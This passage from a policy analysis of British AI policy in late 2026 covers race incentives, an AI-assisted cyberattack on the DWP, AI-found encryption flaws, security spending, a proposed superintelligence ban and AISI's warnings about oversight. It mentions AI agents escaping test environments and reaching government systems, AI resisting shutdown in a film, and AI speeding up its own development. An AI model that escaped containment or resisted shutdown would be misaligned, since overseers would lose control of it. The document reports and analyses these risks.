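| Hasty | 90 − 60 = 30 | 50 − 80 = −30 |

A developer that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. A developer that expects haste does less badly by hurrying. If q is the probability that the rival is hasty, care is the better choice when

42(1 − q) − 50q > 30(1 − q) − 30q

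which simplifies to q < 0.375. Neither side has to want a reckless race. Each only has to believe that there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance of the other cutting corners, and a speech about an enemy who will stop at nothing can push that belief over the line.

If a disaster meant losing 200 points instead of 400, a developer would do better by rushing whatever its rival did, and kinder language would make no difference. Criticism of race talk can therefore influence only developers who already take disaster seriously. The rest would need binding rules enforced by inspectors.

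Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story is largely untrue. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They said that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the government's priority was to spread AI through the economy. In their view, the real race was between American companies, which used the fear of China to argue against regulation.

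Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the American AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up oversight for a supposed lead.

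China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power to build it. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. A secret programme would also not appear in a published plan. The economist Kenneth Rogoff is among those who think the race is real. He wrote in 2026 that neither China nor the US was willing to slow down and that safety was increasingly taking "a back seat". If he is right, changing how people talk about the race would be only a small part of the solution.

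Some people conclude from the same danger that America should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious argument if a reckless rival would otherwise get there first. Rendall and colleagues answer that it assumes China would watch the lead grow without attacking, and that America would give up some of its lead for safety, which they see little sign the Trump administration would do. Aschenbrenner feared permanent dictatorship, and they note that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home.

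The argument is weaker still for Britain, because a British laboratory well behind the Americans would have no lead to give up in exchange for extra safety work. It would probably not make the leaders much more reckless, but it would be one more developer that might make a mistake. If two leading developers each independently had a 10 per cent chance of acting recklessly, the chance that at least one did so would be 19 per cent. A third developer with the same chance would raise it to 27 per cent.

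### What the results of 2026 change

In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were settled during a wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The count comes from djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. It is hardest to reconcile with the view that powerful AI was a long way off.

Hall's assurance that AI was "not moving as quickly as they tell us" looks much less convincing eight months later. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejected the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. By November 2026, they and Bommasani were planning regular tests for signs that AI could automate AI research, though they still disagreed with most forecasts of where that would lead.

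They can fairly reply that they expected AI to improve at work like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But their evidence about open-ended research is getting old. The agent that failed in July used a model that Anthropic has since replaced. In November, METR judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks.

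The slow-diffusion argument still holds as a forecast about growth, because new mathematical results from AI do not shorten clinical trials or lead a builder in Hull to reorganise his accounts. Similarly, Lawrence's complaint still holds because someone still needs to find out what South Cambridgeshire's planning officers want. The case for following cheaply is still sound for everyday work, but it has become weaker for security, because several of the best-known mathematical results came from internal OpenAI models that nobody else could download or rent.

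The results strengthen the remaining argument. Rendall and colleagues think AGI is likely within decades and possibly much sooner, and they oppose racing because they take that prospect seriously. Two of them had already made the case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If AGI is closer than most people thought, there is less time to make it safe, and a race would shorten that time further. Their argument is about America and China, but it applies more strongly to Britain, which would run the same risks with a much smaller chance of winning. Like Hall, they oppose a race, but they don't share her belief that there is time, and they would still want governments to act quickly on safety research and international cooperation.

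## October to December 2026: cyber attacks, biological threats and the security case

In the autumn of 2026, security became the most prominent reason for spending on AI. John Healey, the chancellor, put two-thirds of the AI package he announced that October into security. But ministers and companies made three different security arguments, and only one is directly about building AI in Britain.

### Understanding, defence and independence

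One argument is that the state must understand frontier AI well enough to judge the threats it poses. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared this to factory regulation. Parliament's early laws against child labour in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan treats AISI as the modern equivalent. The comparison counts against the view that Britain needs its own AGI, since the inspectors did not have to run a mill. However, the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI tests models by invitation.

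Another argument is that the state needs AI to defend itself because attackers are using it too. This supports having good tools, regardless of who made them.

The remaining argument is that Britain's armed forces and intelligence agencies should not depend on foreign suppliers, who could withdraw a system in a crisis or learn too much about how Britain uses it. Two days before the Budget, technology bosses made a broader version of this argument, warning that without a comprehensive sovereign strategy Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

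### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. On the night of 26 November 2026 it detected an attempt to break into its systems and took a range of online services down as a precaution. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that the DWP confirmed two days later that the attack was deliberate. Payments continued while the services were down. AIAIAI.FYI (2026), in *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*, reported that the online service for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, returned after six days, but those for pensions and a disability benefit were still down on 2 December. Some of the affected systems held personal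 data, though the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

The government was less consistent about AI's part in the attack. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" AI's role. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said only that the evidence "suggested" AI had played a role, and that investigations were continuing. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that nobody had named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Nor had anyone said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

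The speed of a cyber attack is, alone, weak evidence that AI was used. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a tiny program with no AI, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. An intruder that changed its approach at each obstacle faster than a person could type would be much stronger evidence. Investigators may have seen something like that, but the government has not published it.

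How the attackers used AI also affects what the government should buy. If a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing email, better passwords and staff training may be enough. If an AI agent ran the whole operation, defenders may need software that can respond without waiting for a person.

Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It stressed that these attacks used no new kinds of weakness and that organisations should take basic security measures. The government had not taken these measures itself. In January it admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years, and that it could not meet its target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030. Any competent hacker can exploit a known vulnerability, and AI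 makes vulnerabilities easier to find. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expected AI to let attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "that was once unimaginable". He thought Britain would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028.

### What a count of attacks can show

Burnham also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, November's total was more than six times the monthly average from May to October. Steady growth could produce this result only if the number of attacks roughly doubled every month. Taking November as 1, the six earlier months would then add up to

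1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 63/64

which is just under November's total. A sudden jump in November would also fit the claim.

A change in what investigators record would also make one month's count of AI-assisted attacks exceed the total for the previous six months. In an invented example, investigators deal with 100 attacks every month and classify 10 per cent as AI-assisted from May to October, which makes 60 in total. In November they look harder for AI because everyone is asking about it, and they classify 70 per cent as AI-assisted. November's count is therefore 70, although the overall number of attacks has not changed.

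The label is also broad enough to cover both a criminal who used a chatbot to correct his spelling and an agent that broke into a network by itself. As AI spreads, nearly every attack will involve some of it, and the count will mostly measure how many criminals have adopted the same tools as everyone else. It does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

The claim still has some value because it agrees with the rise the NCSC had reported. It is a good reason to collect better figures and repair weak systems, but a poor basis for deciding how many hundreds of millions of pounds to spend. More useful figures would include the losses from successful attacks and the time attackers take to exploit a weakness after it becomes public.

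The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should help, because it would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it would not cover government departments. Ministers have promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Even after the attack on the DWP, they had not decided whether such a department should have the same duty as a water company.

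### A weakness in encryption

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy for someone with the right key but would take anyone else impossibly long. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

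Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, Martin reports (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and said questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

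On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share them. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the US government. They kept their methods and the exact dates secret. Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards on 30 November.

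The companies also brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC also called for urgent action, but kept to its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. So the companies that know most about the flaws plan to finish about three and a half years before the deadline for Britain's most important systems. A hospital or power company with old equipment cannot switch as fast as an AI company. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. But the systems that are hardest to update are probably in the other 30 per cent, and some may be very sensitive.

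An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a way to break the encryption exists. A message sent under the old encryption is safe only if

years until someone can break it > years it must stay secret

If a diplomatic cable has to stay secret for 20 years and the foreign ministry sends it in 2029 under the old encryption, that encryption has to remain unbroken until 2049. Switching systems in 2030 would not protect a copy that an enemy made in 2029. Each year of delay therefore permanently exposes another year's messages, which is a good case for replacing the old encryption quickly.

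### Would a British laboratory have helped?

A supporter of British frontier research can point out that the companies told the US government, which then told the NCSC, even though the British government has memoranda with both companies. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in encryption also has a reason to keep it secret, because it can use the flaw to read other people's messages. If the NSA had kept this flaw secret, Britain might have gone on trusting the old encryption.

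But the American government also learned of the flaws from companies, without a state programme to build AGI. It heard early because the companies are American and chose to report them. To get the same advantage from its own laboratory, Britain would need unreleased models about as good as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It could pay for one or two training runs at £1 billion each and still be well behind. It would also learn only of the flaws that its own model found.

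Earlier knowledge would also have changed rather little. Britain responded by continuing to replace the old encryption, work that takes engineers, money and firm deadlines. The NCSC could tell organisations what to do without publishing, or perhaps even knowing, every detail of the attack.

Expertise and alliances were therefore enough this time, although Britain was lucky that its ally was willing to share. The cheapest improvement would be for the companies to commit firmly to telling the NCSC about such discoveries at the same time as the US government. They might need American permission, since they consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. A British laboratory would not remove that obstacle, because the discoveries would still belong to American companies.

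### The October package

On 24 October, four days before his first Budget, Healey announced a long list of AI spending. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items and reached £621 million. The items fall into three groups.

| Purpose | Item | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Security | National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
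| | AISI | 120 |
| | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
| | National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| | **Subtotal** | **415** |
| Building companies | Sovereign AI Fund | 60 |
| | Research and procurement | 60 |
| | AI challenge prize | 15 |
| | **Subtotal** | **135** |
| Other | Local partnerships | 30 |
| | AI Economics Institute (over three years) | 23 |
| | Chip-design academy | 18 |
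| | **Subtotal** | **71** |
| **Total** | | **621** |

Security gets 67 per cent and company-building 22 per cent. These categories overlap, because £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British innovators. If that counts as company-building, security's share falls to 63 per cent and company-building's rises to 26 per cent. HM Treasury also lists cyber and national security among the aims of the £100 million procurement scheme it launched earlier in the year, so some of the money for companies also buys defence.

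No item on the list funds the training of a general-purpose model, though the Sovereign AI Fund could invest in a company that trains one. Ministers spent the new money for AI security on testing models, finding weak points in computer systems and watching for disease, which was a sensible response to the threats. They could still support British companies through the fund, which already had £500 million, more than twice AISI's settlement in the 2025 spending review.

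The Prime Minister's Office later said that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is close to the security items above once the Budget's own additions are included. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. The sum is

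£415 million + £40 million + £24 million = £479 million

Rounding probably explains the other £21 million. But Downing Street's description does not mention biology. Without the £165 million for biosecurity, the total is £314 million, so anyone who takes the £500 million to be for AI testing and cyber security will overestimate both.

Sources disagree about the size of the Sovereign AI Fund. The October announcement and Koopman's Budget report both put it at £60 million, but the Cabinet Office said in November that the Budget had given it £140 million. Including the £60 million for research and procurement doesn't explain the difference, because it brings the total to only £120 million. If the £140 million figure is correct and the other items are unchanged, the package totals £765 million, with 63 per cent for security and 28 per cent for companies. This fits Koopman's total of "more than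 £700m" better than the £685 million reached using the lower figure. Security receives more than companies under both figures.

### Biology on borrowed models

The largest item is £165 million for biology. HM Treasury allocates £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to wider surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Unlike the cyber money, this spending responds mainly to a forecast that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, and the probability of that is very uncertain. But earlier detection and better treatments would also help in a natural epidemic, which would make much of the money well spent even if no terrorist ever used AI this way.

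OpenAI is giving the laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. The companies could therefore provide up to two-thirds of its announced resources:

£200 million ÷ (£100 million + £200 million) = 67%

Credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can spend them only with the company that issued them. They also probably cost that company less than their listed price. The promise of "trusted access" to relevant models may be more valuable, because companies usually restrict detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and scientists working on defences need some of the information an attacker would need.

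The laboratory could start work quickly on these terms, years before any British developer could offer an equivalent model, but it would be in trouble if both companies withdrew. Ministers could reduce that risk by making sure that the laboratory owns its data and methods and regularly tests its work on other models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, are also partners, so the laboratory could look to them for alternatives.

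### Agon and the argument for British suppliers

On 23 November the Sovereign AI Fund made its first joint investment with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technologies with both civilian and military uses. They invested in Agon, a London company founded by Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, who had co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train and test military AI, which is slow and expensive to do with real equipment. They might train a system to defend against drones, for example, or check that it still works when an enemy cuts its communications.

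The independence argument is much stronger for Agon than for a general chatbot. A realistic simulator needs details of British weapons, tactics and weaknesses, which the armed forces would not want to give to a foreign company. A foreign government might also restrict the system during a war it opposed. The product is narrow enough for a medium-sized country to afford. The main technical doubt is whether a system that wins simulated battles will work in real ones, where the enemy does things the programmers never thought of.

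The funding round raised $70 million and valued Agon at $450 million. The government did not say how much of the $70 million it provided. If the Sovereign AI Fund put in £10 million, the top of its usual range, it would own about 3 per cent of the company. That would give it more influence than its stake in Ineffable Intelligence does, but not control. Ministers have a better safeguard in the National Security and Investment Act, which covers defence companies.

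Agon's independence is also more European than British. It has an office in Berlin, and Constant wants to build defence AI "in Europe, for Europe". Britain may accept this, because its European allies have similar reasons to worry about American suppliers.

The UK already depends considerably on those suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI puts the American company Palantir's contracts with the health service, the Ministry of Defence and British police forces at over £600 million, nearly as much as the whole October package. Replacing such a company would be a large job, but would not require AGI. Intelligence agencies worried that a supplier might turn off its model remotely could also insist on running it on their own isolated computers.

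### Testing, patching and buying

Most of the threats ministers describe have cheaper remedies than building AGI. The best example is in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which describes two pilots where existing frontier AI helped officials find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems. Like Burnham's count of attacks, that figure does not show how many were serious. But each repair reduced a risk immediately, whereas an AGI project that produced a good model in 2030 would have left the vulnerabilities open until then.

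Some protection requires no AI. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The advice perhaps alarmed people more than it needed to, but a second account is useful whether a bank's systems fail because of an AI attack or a bad update.

Supporters of building AI in Britain reply that this testing and patching depends on access to other people's models. In October AISI began to evaluate the latest generation of models after working with their developers and the US government, so it may now need the goodwill of both. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but did not require it. A company that expected an embarrassing result could delay or refuse a test, and a company could make the government's cyber defences much more expensive by raising its prices.

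The worry is justified, but a British model would only partly solve it. A good enough model could replace some of the tools the government rents, but AISI would still need to know what everyone else's models can do. A legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain would address that need directly and cost far less. Companies might respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere, as OpenAI did with Sora, and ministers would have to accept some delays.

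Such a law would not have covered the models that found the flaws in encryption, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not released them. To test a model that an American company uses only internally, Britain would need the company's consent or an agreement with the US government. Britain could make its own rules for models that DeepMind develops in London.

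## September to December 2026: loss of control and the call for limits on research

Better testing and faster repairs protect people against hackers, but they would be much less useful against an AI system that nobody could correct or switch off. AISI had studied this danger since 2023, but in the autumn of 2026 a growing number of politicians wanted to go further and stop some AI research.

### Faster safety research or slower AI

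Public safety research and a ban on superintelligence are both answers to the worry that AI will become very powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers at their present pace need eight years to find reliable methods of control, and that systems dangerous enough to need those methods are five years away. The government could pay for enough safety research to do eight years' work in five, which means working

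8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

times as fast. Or it could help to delay the dangerous systems by three years.

Britain is better placed to speed up safety research than to restrict AI research, because a laboratory in California can use safety methods discovered in London but does not have to obey a British ban. However, money does not reliably speed up research when nobody knows what the answer looks like. Safety research can also make AI more useful, and so speed up the industry. For example, researchers concerned about safety helped develop the training from human feedback that later made ChatGPT good at following instructions.

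Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recent months had convinced him that funding risk prevention was not enough, and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would either deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Amodei has a commercial interest in this advice because Anthropic would gain if its rivals slowed down, but a slowdown would also cost Anthropic sales.

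### What Sobel's Bill would ban

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted the Bill. Sobel had already argued for regulation the previous December in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article for the website LabourList. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that bills like this seldom become law without government support, and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

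ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human ability, and a system that could do these things would count even if it always obeyed its owner.

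Nobody could safely build such a system to see whether it met the definition, so the draft also restricts three "precursors" that might lead to one:

- **Resources**, starting with compute. Suppliers chosen by the Home Secretary would have to record who used their chips, and every supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to break into computers, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire large sums of money, or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction.
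- **Automated AI research**, in which AI does a substantial part of the work without a person approving each important stage in advance.

It would be a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, to operate it, or to pursue automated AI research. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. Neither good intentions nor a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

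The Home Secretary could send inspectors into laboratories and order companies to stop particular activities. An emergency direction could restrict a dangerous system for six months at a time, even if its developer had broken no law. Inspectors could test a model without the company watching, which would make it harder for a developer to train its models to pass the test. AISI has none of these powers and relies on invitations.

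ControlAI's draft could make some of AISI's own work illegal. Testers sometimes train a model further to find out how much harm it could do, and this could count as helping to develop superintelligence because the draft's definition includes work designed to improve a precursor skill. The draft applies to the Crown and has no exemption for AISI or the intelligence agencies. A law meant to prevent loss of control should protect the people who study it, and Parliament could easily add an exemption.

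### The case in Parliament and the government's refusal

Members of both Houses had made similar arguments before Sobel introduced his Bill. In a Commons debate in December 2025, one MP argued for regulating AI while keeping its benefits (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The MP described new medicines designed by AI, some already in clinical trials. The main example of AI's dangers was a large cyber attack that Anthropic had revealed the month before, in which AI had done nearly all the work.

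The following month, a peer asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests are close to the main aims of Sobel's Bill. The peer also mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI does not let anyone switch it off, though a film is not evidence of the risk.

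In July, the minister answering in the Lords said AI could bring significant advances in science, productivity and living standards "if adopted securely". The government was developing Britain's own capability and preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", while AISI kept it informed about what models could do. In this view, the state needed better information and faster growth, and did not need to ban any line of research.

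Public concern grew on 9 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies then attracted even more attention. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers (about 5 per cent of the two Houses) asked Burnham to support Sobel's Bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed.

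The government replied that it was exploring future interventions but that the Bill was not the right approach, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*.

The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November, but MPs probably ran out of time before reaching it. This often happens to Ten Minute Rule bills, which wait behind other backbenchers' bills. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a separate debate, to be led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first of its kind. Lake wanted binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement (Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). He argued that Britain owed it to future generations to act while it still could.

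Ministers could answer that future generations also need new medicines. The Bill would largely leave alone the specialised systems behind the medical benefits ministers usually cite, such as help with X-rays and stroke scans. The conflict is over general-purpose models, which might speed up much more of medicine but are also the most likely to acquire the skills that ControlAI wants to restrict.

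### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two pieces of evidence in November made the danger harder to dismiss as remote. One was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used some of the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, a safety method that took two years to develop would have to work on models that had made as much progress as previously took four years.

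The estimate covers one company and only tasks with clear goals. Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing that evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means MPs have to write laws about the trend without seeing the best evidence on it.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. Both an outside evaluator and the developer now claim that AI is speeding up its own development, though part of that claim is still a forecast.

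*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that people worry too much about self-improvement. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem people do: the successor may not share its goals. Salib argues that an AI that cares about its goals therefore has a reason to hold back. He also warns that restrictions based on the wrong danger could block safety breakthroughs and distract people from more serious risks. His argument is reassuring about an AI acting on its own, but it is less relevant to what METR measured, where a company tells AI to help build the next model whether or not the AI wants to.

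### AISI's letter

The second piece of evidence was a four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November, from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and the committee member Liam Byrne published a transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

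The directors made three claims, with different degrees of confidence:

- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
- How far this will go is "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement.
- On the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors believed this but remained highly uncertain about it.

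The Straits Times also quotes their view that present safety methods have "significant limitations". They found "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This doesn't show that the methods will fail, but it is a reason not to rely on them for such systems.

Some reporting made the letter sound firmer than it was. The Straits Times quoted AISI as saying that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript, Burnham says these words himself after he finishes quoting the letter.

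AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, had already said in May that she lost sleep over how quickly AI was moving compared with the governments that had to respond to it (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has served as AISI's chief scientist, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

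Irving's title matters for the test of urgency, in which c is the loss from acting before another year's evidence arrives. If the important answers will come too late, there is little to gain by waiting for them, and c is small for safety research. For a ban, c also includes the benefits that people miss while it lasts. And if the evidence is as poor as Irving thinks, it is hard to say why the chance of disaster should be 50 per cent rather than 5. The case for a ban depends on which figure is nearer the truth much more than the case for more safety research, which holds at either.

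### Ten gaps in the law

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later the committee, which Byrne chairs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from its long-term inquiry into AI.

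The MPs found that AISI was very good at testing but had no authority. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would get access to a model before release or a report when something went wrong. If AISI judged a model dangerous and the company disagreed, nobody was required to act. The MPs listed ten gaps in the law, and ControlAI's draft Bill would fill only some of them.

| Gap identified by MPs | Would ControlAI's draft fill it? |
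|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Partly; it defines superintelligence but leaves most thresholds to ministers |
| No legal right of access to models | Yes, through inspections |
| No independent check on safety claims | Partly; inspectors could test models |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Partly; it restricts training and automated research |
| No proof of safety required before release | No |
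| No duty to report incidents | Only for compute suppliers that suspect an offence |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes, through suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No specific rule |
| Inadequate liability and redress | It adds criminal penalties but no compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Yes |

Most of these gaps concern models that exist now, so Parliament could fill them without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The MPs wanted targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. They thought none of these would be enough alone.

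Giving a regulator the power to halt a model would be the biggest change. The regulator could stop a British bank or hospital from using an unsafe system, and the threat of losing British customers might persuade a company to fix it. But, as the committee acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach. A British order would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model, or stop criminals abroad from using one. It would also come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

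There is a good case for giving this power to a separate body. Companies share sensitive information with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and the committee wanted to protect that cooperation. AISI could do the tests and give its results to a regulator that held the power. Companies might still cooperate less if they knew a regulator would see the results, so AISI would probably also need a legal right of access.

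The committee argued that regulation would increase trust and so help AI spread through the economy. Camrose had made the same argument in 2023, but the MPs could now cite incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems.

Sobel had concerns besides extinction. Six days after he introduced his Bill, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report deals with more familiar harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy.

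### Burnham's principles and the Manchester Compact

In September Burnham had promised to use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said governments should take the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November, after quoting AISI's letter, he gave the Liaison Committee four principles for the agreement:

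1. People stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He told MPs that some people in the AI companies had said intervention was needed. The Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and said the G20 agreement would be called the Manchester Compact. AISI will offer its expertise to other countries and will propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

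None of the principles forbids superintelligence outright, but a strict reading of the first might do so for now. If developers had to prove they could control a much more capable system before building it, they could not build it yet, because AISI has no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on such systems. The principle would change very little if developers only had to promise to try, so the Compact's value depends on which reading the G20 adopts.

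Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. This fourth principle would make Britain more dependent on American companies if it were applied as a strict rule against releasing open-weight models. Criminals can use such models, but the models are also Britain's best fallback if an American supplier cuts it off.

The timetable is slow compared with the technology. G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If AI's abilities double every four months, as Kendall said in April, they will increase eightfold in the year before that summit. Ministers still want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would give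 companies less reason to move abroad, but Britain could require incident reports or whistleblower protection without waiting for China.

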